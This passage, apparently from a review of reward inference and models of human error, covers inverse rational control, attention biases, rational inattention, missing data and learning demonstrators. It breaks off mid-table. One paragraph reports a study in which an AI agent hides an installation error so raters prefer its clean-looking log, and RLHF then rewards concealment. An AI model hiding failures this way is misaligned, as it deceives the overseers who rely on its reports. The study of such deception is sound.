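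The last step is to find the $\theta$ that best explains the recorded behaviour. Because the player's observations are hidden, the observer starts with a guess at $\theta$ and samples 50 sequences of observations and beliefs that could lie behind the recorded movements. It then adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_{l}\sum_t\Big[\ln O(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta)+\ln\pi(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big],$$

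where $l$ numbers the samples and $O$ is the probability of an observation in a given state. The first term measures how plausible the sampled observations are, and the second measures how well the resulting beliefs explain the player's actions. The observer draws new samples with the improved $\theta$ and repeats the process until $\theta$ settles.

With simulated players, the estimates closely matched the true values. The data covered 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 time steps each, a realistic amount because people and animals do the task hundreds of times. In the 2019 version, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow found that the true values almost always lay within the 95 per cent confidence intervals and the reconstructed beliefs closely followed the players' actual beliefs. However, the simulated players came from the same family of models that the observer was searching. Daptardar and colleagues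 acknowledge that a fit to real behaviour would not prove that a real player belongs to that family.

Researchers have since applied the method to real players. In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) inferred that a monkey valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. This conclusion depends on whether the model correctly separated the value of a target from the effort and uncertainty of turning towards it.

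*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 people with autism and 25 without. For any single parameter, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty in each person's estimate. A combination of parameters separated the groups better, and the parameter that contributed most was how far people thought the joystick turned them. This pattern makes sense if the parameters can partly compensate for each other, as in the example of the two players. But Chen and colleagues chose the combination that best separated these 39 people and report no test on anyone else, so some of the separation may be due to chance.

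When people respond to a changing stimulus by moving continuously, an analysis that ignores the variability of their movements underestimates how well they perceive it. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* corrects this bias with a related method that estimates perception, movement variability, costs and beliefs about the stimulus together. It uses both simulations and previously published data.

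Inverse rational control can infer rewards and beliefs together because it restricts both to a few unknown parameters. The observer must already know the real dynamics, the structure of the task and the form of the reward. In the firefly task, for example, the observer knows that the player is trying to reach the firefly. The observer of the boat did not know which bank the beginner wanted to reach, and more precise parameter estimates would not have revealed it.

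### Leaving objects out of the plan

A driver may know how ice affects a car and still plan as if the road were clear, because they are not paying attention to the ice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer such habits of attention from behaviour.

They start from a theory in cognitive science called value-guided construal. The person picks a subset $C$ of the objects in a scene, called a construal, and plans perfectly for a world that contains only those objects. The value of a construal is

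$$\text{VOR}(s,C)=V(s,\pi_C)-|C|.$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward that the simplified plan would collect in the real world, and each object costs one point of attention. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias $\lambda_i$ for each type of object, which is positive if the person tends to notice it and negative if they tend to overlook it. With $\phi_i(s,C)$ as the number of objects of type $i$ in the construal, the person chooses $C$ with probability

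$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C)+\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(s,C)}.$$

Suppose a plan that accounts for a patch of ice has a reward of 90. Ignoring the ice reduces the reward to 86 on an open road, or to 50 beside parked cars, where a skid could cause a crash. The probability that the driver notices the ice is then as follows.

| | No bias | Bias of −10 | Bias of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
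| Ice on an open road | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Ice beside parked cars | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A driver with a moderate bias overlooks ice only where it does little harm. In the study, a simulated driver with this bias crossed one ice patch but avoided a second. A driver with a strong bias crossed both and risked hitting the parked cars.

Oddly, the theory requires the driver to have worked out what would happen if they ignored the ice before they can know that ignoring it is safe. The theory is more plausible as a description of habits that people learn through practice than of how a driver thinks on an unfamiliar road.

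The observer does not see the construal, and so sums over all of them:

$$P(\text{trip}\mid\lambda)=\sum_C\pi_\lambda(C\mid s_1)\prod_t\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Jacob and colleagues sum over planning budgets in much the same way, but Banerjee and colleagues model a driver who chooses one construal at the start of the trip and keeps it throughout.

In a small grid world, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with different biases towards ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, they recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars even if they have a strong bias against doing so. Likewise, in the table, biases of 0 and −10 lead to the same behaviour beside parked cars, so an observer who saw the driver only there could not distinguish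 the two biases.

### A driver whom a fitted reward does not explain

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether IRL could imitate an inattentive driver by assigning the wrong rewards, for example by inferring that the driver enjoys driving on ice. Their simulated driver made 100 trips in a scenario with ice patches, some of them between traffic cones, and tended to overlook ice and notice cones.

IRL was given the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or cars. It could then fit a reward for driving on ice, a separate reward for ice between cones, the noise in the driver's choices, and the discount factor. The best-fitting driver was much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

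The result applies only to the rewards that Banerjee and colleagues allowed. A separate reward for every action in every state, such as $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, could reproduce how often the driver takes each action in each position, but it would miss the pattern within a trip. Suppose the driver overlooks ice on half of all trips, crossing two patches on each of those trips and neither on the others. If the driver returns to the same position between the patches either way, a policy that depends only on position predicts that they will cross both patches on a quarter of trips, when they actually do so on half. The driver's choice at the first patch shows what they are attending to, which a reward function cannot represent.

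Banerjee and colleagues then used ten scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and a neural network trained to drive in the simulator controlled the observed car. To simulate inattention, Banerjee and colleagues hid vehicles from the network. They let the driver attend to only one other vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 construals instead of more than 32,000.

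Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases towards vehicles depending on how those vehicles were moving, and reliably recovered the biases from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The study shows that the computation is feasible in complicated traffic, but it does not yet provide evidence about human attention, since both the driving and the biases were artificial. They name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

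The observer must know the true reward, the real dynamics, every object in the scene and the types of bias the driver might have. The method therefore takes what the driver wants as given and infers how the driver's attention works. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

### When information has a price

Attention can also vary in degree. A shopper may glance at a product or study it closely, depending on how much is at stake. In what economists call rational inattention, people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it.

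Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, define such a person as follows. The person has prior beliefs $\mu(x)$ about the state $x$ and chooses an attention strategy $\alpha(s\mid x)$, the probability of receiving each signal $s$ in each state. After seeing a signal, they update their beliefs and take the action with the highest expected utility $u(x,a)$. They choose the strategy that maximises

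$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a\sum_x p(x\mid s)\,u(x,a)\Big]-C(\mu,\alpha),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the information. The observer sees the true state and the action, but not the signal.

Suppose half of all products are good. Buying a good one gains the shopper $v$, buying a bad one loses $v$, and not buying gains nothing. A shopper who judges products correctly with probability $q$ gains $v(q-\tfrac12)$ on average, before subtracting the cost of attention.

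A common assumption is that the cost is $\kappa$ per unit of Shannon information, the standard measure of how much a signal reduces uncertainty. The best strategy in this example then leads the shopper to judge correctly with probability

$$q=\frac{e^{v/\kappa}}{1+e^{v/\kappa}}.$$

If the observer sees the shopper judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, $v/\kappa=\ln4\approx1.39$. This is the formula for noisy rationality with $1/\kappa$ in place of $\beta$, so the observer again learns only a ratio.

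The observer can put bounds on the cost of attention without assuming a formula for it, by changing the stakes. Suppose the shopper is right 80 per cent of the time at the original stakes and 95 per cent of the time when the observer triples them. The shopper did not give the choice extra attention when the added accuracy would have been worth $0.15v$, but did when it was worth $0.45v$, so the cost of that attention must lie between the two values. Testing more levels of stakes would narrow the range, but the observer would still know the cost only in units of $v$.

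Some choices do not fit any cost of attention. Suppose the shopper is right 80 per cent of the time at the original stakes but only 70 per cent of the time at triple stakes. Their total gain is $0.3v+0.6v=0.9v$. Swapping the two attention strategies would raise it to $0.2v+0.9v=1.1v$ for the same total cost of attention, so a rationally inattentive shopper would have swapped them. The observer can rule out rational inattention in this way only if they know that the shopper's stakes really tripled.

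Hoiles and colleagues use a test of this kind, which they credit to the economists Caplin, Dean and Martin. It first checks whether any utility function and information cost could explain the data, and only then estimates them, whereas ordinary IRL assumes that the person is maximising something. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends reporting the whole set of utility functions that fit the choices, because any single estimate would be arbitrary. The observer can still use the set to predict what the person will do next.

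Hoiles and colleagues applied the test to YouTube. The state was a video's popularity, measured by its views, and the action was how much viewers commented and whether they liked or disliked the video. They sorted videos by category, or by features such as thumbnails and descriptions, and treated the roughly 3,500 viewers of each set as a single decision maker. Most groups of viewers passed the test, and their inferred utilities favoured commenting on popular videos.

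This finding is weak evidence about individual viewers, because a group can behave consistently even if its members do not. Passing the test also shows only that some combination of utility and attention cost fits the data. Viewers could also pass if they comment more on popular videos because they see more comments there, without weighing the cost of attention. The method requires the observer to know the true state, the possible actions and the decision maker's prior beliefs.

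### Users who forget

People can also act on false beliefs because they have forgotten what they saw. Inverse rational control assumes perfect memory. In *More Than Irrational* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski modelled a user whose memories decay and built an assistant that infers how forgetful the user is.

Zhu and colleagues simulate a user moving through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user has to go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability $\theta$ of disappearing from memory. The user then recomputes their beliefs from the remaining memories and takes the best action given those beliefs. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of $\theta$, so the user has adapted to being forgetful.

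With perfect memory, the user looks at the object once and walks to the correct arm. At $\theta=0.4$, the user looks at the object for longer. Looking longer helps because a single sighting has only a 13 per cent chance of being remembered after four steps, while the chance of remembering at least one of five sightings is 50 per cent. At $\theta=0.7$, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta=1$, looking is pointless, so the user goes straight to an arm at random. An observer who knew nothing about memory might conclude that the user with $\theta=0.4$ enjoys looking at the object and that the user with $\theta=1$ doesn't care about the reward.

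To infer $\theta$, the observer considers many candidate values and, for each one, simulates many versions of what the user might still remember. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the candidates and simulated memories that made that action likely. This technique, called nested particle filtering, lets the observer update its estimate while the user is still moving.

After 100 steps the average error in $\theta$ was below 0.01, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. The observer had to choose among only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which made the task easier. Even so, when the true value was 0.4, the observer took some time to rule out 0.6, because users with these two values often behave alike.

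Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind users of what they had seen or tell them where to go, with a small penalty for reminders and a larger one for directions. The assistant learned not to intervene when $\theta$ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful users, often just before they had to choose an arm. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on directions, since these users would probably forget a reminder immediately.

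Knowing the cause of the mistakes is useful here, because an assistant that treated every wrong turn as random error would have no reason to prefer giving a reminder to giving a direction. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they say that real memory is probably more complicated than their model. The assistant must also know the maze, how memories decay and the user's goal. If a user chose the other arm because they liked it better, the assistant would conclude that they had forgotten something and try to correct them. The assistant must also know everything the user has observed, because otherwise it cannot recognise what they have forgotten.

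## When the demonstrator has seen or learned something the observer has not

An assistant for a forgetful user needs a record of everything the user has observed, but few records of real behaviour are that complete. A doctor notices that a patient looks pale, a shopper overlooks the cheaper brand, and a newcomer to a city is still trying out its restaurants. All three may choose sensibly given what they have seen, yet look irrational to an observer who has seen something different. They may plan well and have an accurate internal dynamics model, in which case the mistake is in what the observer assumes they saw.

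### Observations missing from the record

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure and do best on treatment A, while the rest do best on treatment B. Doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. A noisily rational observer with $\beta=1$ sees doctors choose B 75 per cent of the time and concludes that B is better for everyone by $\ln 3\approx1.1$ points of reward, and that doctors choose wrongly for a quarter of patients. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would give B to every patient, including those who need A.

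*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in driving. A driver reacts when the car in front slows down, but the record leaves out this deceleration, which also affects the distance between the cars. In the example, the policy IRL derives earns only half the driver's reward.

The medical data fit both careless doctors and an incomplete record, so an observer has to decide which to trust. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and ask how much information must be missing if every decision was close to optimal. They do not try to reconstruct the missing facts. Instead, they give each trajectory $n$, such as one patient's hospital stay, a list of numbers $z_n$ that stands for whatever the expert knew and the record lacks. They then look for the smallest such lists that bring the expert's actions $a_{nt}$ within a tolerance $\zeta$ of an optimal policy:

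$$\min_{z,\theta}\sum_n\|z_n\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\|\le\zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded observation at step $t$. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. At the other extreme, $z_n$ could list all the expert's actions, which would explain them all without teaching the observer anything.

The size of $z_n$ means little unless something fixes its effect on the reward, because a model could halve $z_n$ and double its effect. Benac and colleagues therefore let it enter the reward in only one way:

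$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_k e^{-\|x-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,(z_n)_{k,a}.$$

All trajectories share the reward $\bar r$. Each centre $\mu_k$ marks a region of recorded situations, and $(z_n)_{k,a}$ is a bonus or penalty for action $a$ near that centre during trajectory $n$.

The algorithm, minimum-perturbation IRL, has two phases. The first sets every $z_n$ to zero and fits the shared reward as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The second freezes that reward and fits the $z_n$, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the predictions at $z_n=0$ close to those from the first phase, so any improvement has to come from $z_n$. The size penalty applies once per trajectory, however many decisions a coefficient helps to explain, so a lasting fact about a patient incurs a smaller penalty than a series of unrelated adjustments.

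In the simplest test, a simulated traveller walks to a central square and turns left or right according to a hidden variable. Ordinary IRL matched 99.9 per cent of actions outside the square but only 67.9 per cent inside it. The new method matched 99.6 per cent inside, with an average $z_n$ of size 1.2. The size was 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two successive turns and 2.7 when each turn had its own variable. The size therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

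Benac and colleagues also used a cancer treatment simulator and records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the records, clinicians decided each hour whether to give fluids, give a drug that raises blood pressure, do both or do neither. The table shows how often each method matched the experts' actions as the researchers hid more of the data.

| Data | What the observer sees | Ordinary IRL | With $z_n$ | Size of $z_n$ |
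|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

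In the intensive care data, weakly predictive features hardly changed the size of $z_n$, while the full record more than halved it. This is good evidence that the measure responds to information that matters for decisions, but much weaker evidence that the remaining 5.63 represents things the clinicians knew. Clinicians who make mistakes, or who differ in their habits or values, would also produce a large $z_n$. A simulation with careless experts and a complete record would show how large $z_n$ can get from mistakes alone.

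The match of about 90 per cent is also less impressive than it looks. With 30 centres and four possible actions, the method fits 120 coefficients to about 60 decisions for each stay, although the penalty pushes many of them towards zero. The match is measured on those same decisions, so it is not comparable with the 50 to 60 per cent accuracy that Benac and colleagues cite for earlier methods.

The second phase freezes the shared reward, so the method does not correct what ordinary IRL inferred from the incomplete data. In the blood pressure example, the shared reward would still favour B. The method is more useful for flagging datasets that may be too incomplete to show what the experts wanted.

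### Options the person never considered

An observer can have a complete record of what a person did and still be wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. But the shopper considered only one packet, so the purchase is no evidence about which of the two they would prefer.

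Economists face the same difficulty. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that the basic argument for revealed preference fails when the observer doesn't know the person's options. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that a hidden trait can affect both options and preferences. For example, a shopper who is short of cash may care more about price and be unable to afford half the products.

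The noisily rational rule compares the chosen option with everything else in the choice set, the set of things the person could have done. An observer who assumes the wrong choice set therefore misjudges how strongly each choice supports each reward function. The observer discovers the mistake if the person picks something outside the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues sort the undetected mistakes into five classes, according to whether the person could choose the best option and how the assumed set differs from the real one.

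They tested each class 24 times in simulated grids, where a demonstrator chose the best available path past patches of lava. The last column gives the average regret, the true reward an observer loses by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Options the observer assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
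| A2 | Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too many | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes about options did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

In those cases the observer inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose a driver knows two routes home, of 60 and 70 minutes, and takes the shorter one. The observer assumes $\beta=1$ and thinks it equally likely that each ten minutes of driving is worth $-1$ or $+1$ to the driver. Knowing the real options, the observer would be 73 per cent sure that the driver dislikes driving. If the observer instead wrongly believes the options were routes of 30, 40 and 60 minutes, the driver seems to have picked the longest, and the observer becomes 96 per cent sure that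 they enjoy driving. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in the lava grids. The demonstrator took the better of two bad paths, and the observer concluded that it liked both lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This helps only modestly in the driving example, where adding the 70-minute route to the observer's list lowers the false confidence from 96 to 88 per cent. It would not help in the peanut example, where the observer's mistake is to assume an option that the shopper never considered.

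They also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the real set and the assumed one changes the sign of the regret but not its size. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This symmetry explains the opposite results for A1 and A2, but real mistakes are unlikely to be symmetric. For example, an observer with a full list of products will more often overestimate than underestimate how many of them a shopper noticed. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at a marked goal, and the observer's regret was 0.666.

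People who rate AI systems may also see only part of what they are judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If the agent hides an error message, the rater may prefer a failed installation because its log looks clean, and standard RLHF then rewards hiding errors. An observer that knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log can take this into account. In simulations, this gave the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF did not, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Even this observer cannot learn how a rater values each of two outcomes if they always look the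 same to the rater. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model beliefs about a few features, such as whether a robot hand really grasped a ball. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur, but they have not yet tested the approach on real raters.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

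Unlike the shopper, the newcomer trying out restaurants gains information while choosing. Standard Bayesian IRL assumes one fixed policy, so it treats a first visit and a hundredth visit as equally good evidence of taste.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows that a helper who lacks the demonstrator's information can make permanent errors. A person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards they don't know. The person sees the reward after each choice, while the helper sees only the choices. If the person already knew which option they preferred and made only random mistakes, a helper who copied their most frequent choice would eventually settle on the best option. The paper proves that the same helper may never do so if the person is a greedy learner, who always takes the option with the highest average reward so far.

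Suppose a diner knows that soup is worth 0.5 to them but has never tried curry, which would be worth 1 to them 70 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. If their first curry is worth 0, a greedy diner never orders it again, because its average so far is 0. An observer who assumes the diner is noisily rational then grows more certain every day that the diner prefers soup. A better helper would occasionally serve each dish, but less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that this works in the long run if the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far.

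A person who learns poorly can be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure, so they never settle on the best option. But the helper can tell from each choice whether the previous one succeeded, and can learn as much as if it had seen the rewards itself.

Learning can therefore give an observer information that settled behaviour hides. Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, give a positive answer for certain known learning rules. One rule tries all remaining options in turn, and drops an option once its average reward falls behind the leader's by

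$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of times the learner has tried it and $T$ is the planned number of trials. Suppose an engineer uses this rule to compare battery-charging methods, with $T=10{,}000$. An observer who sees the engineer drop a method after 200 tries can infer that it was about 0.61 worse than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the engineer dropped it after 800 tries, the gap was only about 0.30. Someone who watched only the final choice would know which method won, but not by how much.

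Guo and colleagues prove that the observer's error cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt m$, so the learner has to keep trying an inferior option for the observer to measure it precisely. The timing of these trials must also depend on the rewards, because someone who experiments for a fixed period and then commits to the winner reveals only which option won. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) instead assume that the learner always adjusts their behaviour in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so each change is evidence about the reward.

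People rarely follow a rule that the observer knows, so Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. As before, the learner sees the rewards and the observer sees only the learner's behaviour.

Their first assumption concerns only how well the learner does. The learner's regret after $T$ choices is the reward they missed by not taking the best action every time:

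$$\text{Reg}_T=\sum_{t\le T}\big(R_{\text{best}}-R(a_t)\big),$$

where $R(a_t)$ is the true reward of the action taken at step $t$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ is that of the best action.

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices $T$, so its average regret per choice shrinks to zero. An observer who always guesses that the learner's last action is the best one can then do nearly as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's. When there are several situations, the observer remembers the learner's last action in each.

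The observer cannot count on learning more than this. Suppose a diner orders curry every day. The diner has no regret whether curry is the only good dish or all the dishes are equally good. However long the observer watches, any estimate of how good the other dishes are must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases. This is compatible with the result for the engineer, because a learner can have low regret without experimenting in an informative way.

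The second assumption is that the learner applies the noisily rational rule to their current estimate $\hat R_t$ of the rewards, and that the total error in these estimates also grows more slowly than $T$. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action, then estimates the difference in reward between two actions by dividing the log-odds between them by $\beta$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt T$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error shrinks to zero. They prove a similar result for tasks with many states that gives less weight to states the learner rarely visits.

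An observer who assumed a fixed policy would make the same calculation. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which ignoring the learning causes no lasting error, because later choices eventually outnumber the early experiments. Suppose a diner values curry 2 points more than soup, with $\beta=1$, but orders them equally often for the first 100 meals before learning this. The observer's estimate of the difference is about 0.8 after 200 meals, 1.7 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000, but few people leave a record that long of one kind of choice.

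The guarantee also requires the learner to eventually discover the true rewards, and the diner who gave up on curry never does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect convergence does not capture bounded rationality. Their positive result for no-regret learners is limited to identifying the best action, which may not help in a new environment, where that action may be unavailable.

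### Telling missing information from limited reasoning

An experimenter can change the task to test whether surprising choices come from limited planning or from private information. Making a maze harder to search, without hiding any of it, should produce more errors in someone with a limited capacity to plan. If a doctor's surprising choices come from unrecorded facts, they should disappear when the doctor has to decide from the written record alone. An observer who has only existing data has to look for choices that no private information could justify.

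Caplin and Martin (2011) developed such a test in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. Suppose a prize is in the left-hand box 80 per cent of the time, and a person picks each box half the time, wherever the prize is. Even when they pick the right-hand box, the prize is in the left-hand box 80 per cent of the time. No partial glimpse of the boxes could justify these choices for someone who wants the prize and knows how reliable their glimpses are.

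Now suppose each box holds the prize half the time and the person picks correctly 80 per cent of the time. These choices pass the test because an imperfect glimpse of the prize would explain them. But a person who saw the prize clearly and chose wrongly by mistake one time in five would produce the same data. The test can therefore rule out missing information as a full explanation but cannot confirm it. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, participants made many mistakes and still passed.

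The test also requires the observer to know where the prize was. Medical records show how patients fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on the other one. Two quite different explanations can then fit:

- Treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 80 per cent. Doctors give A to a random quarter of patients by mistake.
- The quarter of patients with low blood pressure are harder to treat. A cures 60 per cent of them and B only 40 per cent, while B cures 80 per cent of the others. Doctors make no mistakes.

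In both cases, a quarter of patients receive A and 60 per cent of them recover, while 80 per cent of those on B recover. More records from the same doctors would not help tell the two cases apart.

If the hospital assigns patients at random, a doctor with different habits could show which explanation is right. Suppose this doctor gives A to only 5 per cent of patients and, under the second explanation, those patients all have low blood pressure. This doctor's recovery rate would then be 79 per cent under the first explanation and 71 per cent under the second, compared with 75 per cent for the other doctors.

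*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to New York City judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. The data show whether released defendants returned to court, but not what detained defendants would have done. Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions could come from a judge who makes no systematic mistakes. The judge might value different outcomes for different defendants, or have learned something in court that is missing from the data.

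Two assumptions make mistakes detectable. The first is that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not what the judge values. The second is that the city assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so the results of lenient judges put an upper bound on how badly defendants detained by stricter judges could have behaved. Suppose 40 per cent of one group that a judge released failed to return, while at most 30 per cent of another group that the judge detained would have done so. If the groups differ only in characteristics that don't affect what the judge values, no private information can justify releasing the first group and detaining the second.

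Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013, mainly because they reacted too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants. The estimate is reliable only if the assumption about judges' values is correct. A judge who detains people with long records because they might commit new crimes, not because they might miss a court date, could fail the test without making any mistake. The test also does not show why a judge errs. The cause could be inattention, a misleading rule of thumb or a false belief.

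*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that when two people decide one after the other, and nobody sees what the rejected options would have led to, an observer cannot identify which of them is better informed. The observer has a better chance if the decision makers must also forecast the consequences of the actions they take. In the hospital example, a doctor who chose A because of low blood pressure would correctly forecast a 60 per cent chance of recovery. A doctor who meant to give B but picked up the wrong drug would forecast 80 per cent.

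## The case for learning the human model from data

An observer who writes a human model by hand has to guess why a judge releases the wrong defendants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a more familiar case, in which a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline despite losing sleep over it. This is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

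An observer who assumes the student is noisily rational can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may do worse, by concluding that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

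Hyperbolic discounting is a real bias, but it is the wrong one to assume here. People show many biases, often several at once, and nobody has a complete list. Shah and colleagues therefore ask whether an observer could learn a person's whole planner from data. Models that estimate each person's skill already learn part of the planner, but they fix the form of the errors in advance.

### What the observer still has to assume

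Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner can be any function, any behaviour is compatible with any reward. Shah and colleagues therefore start by assuming that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This assumption, together with a preference for simple planners, discourages explanations that need a new planner for every task.

It does not rule out a planner that works backwards. Someone who perfectly pursues a reward $R$ behaves exactly like someone who seeks the worst possible outcome under $-R$, in every task. An assistant that settled on the second explanation would do the opposite of what the person wants. Shah and colleagues consider two further assumptions, either of which excludes it:

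- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the person is trying to achieve in some of the tasks.

Knowing the rewards for some tasks helps in the same way as asking the beginner to steer the boat to the left bank. But what the observer learns about the planner from those tasks must also hold for the others. Shah and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

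### A planner with adjustable parts

To learn a planner, the observer needs a family of planners to search. Shah and colleagues use a value iteration network, a neural network modelled on a standard planning method called value iteration. This method starts with a rough value for every state and improves these values by repeatedly applying the equation for the optimal Q-function. On a grid, an action leads only to nearby squares, so the network can use the same small set of weights at every square to average over the possible next states.

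The network leaves those weights adjustable. If they put too much weight on the square a person is aiming for, for example, the network plans like someone who underestimates the risk of slipping. Given a map $w$ and a reward function $R$, it outputs a policy $f_\theta(w,R)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The observer measures the mismatch with the demonstrator's policies $\pi_i$ by

$$L(\theta,R_1,\dots,R_n)=\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(w_i,R_i),\pi_i\big),$$

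where $\ell$ is the cross entropy, which is high when the network gives low probability to what the demonstrator does. Gradient descent can reduce $L$ by adjusting the weights, the rewards or both.

When some rewards are known, the observer first uses those tasks to fit the network's weights, then freezes the weights and fits the rewards in the remaining tasks. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 tasks for the first step and 1,000 for the second. When no rewards are known, the observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner. It then uses the network to initially estimate the rewards in all 8,000 tasks, and finally adjusts the weights and rewards together. This method uses the near-optimality assumption only to set the initial weights and rewards.

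### Mixed results in 2019

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter (like Alice and Beth), a shortsighted planner, one that overestimated the chance of a move going as intended, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table averages these scores.

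| Human model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
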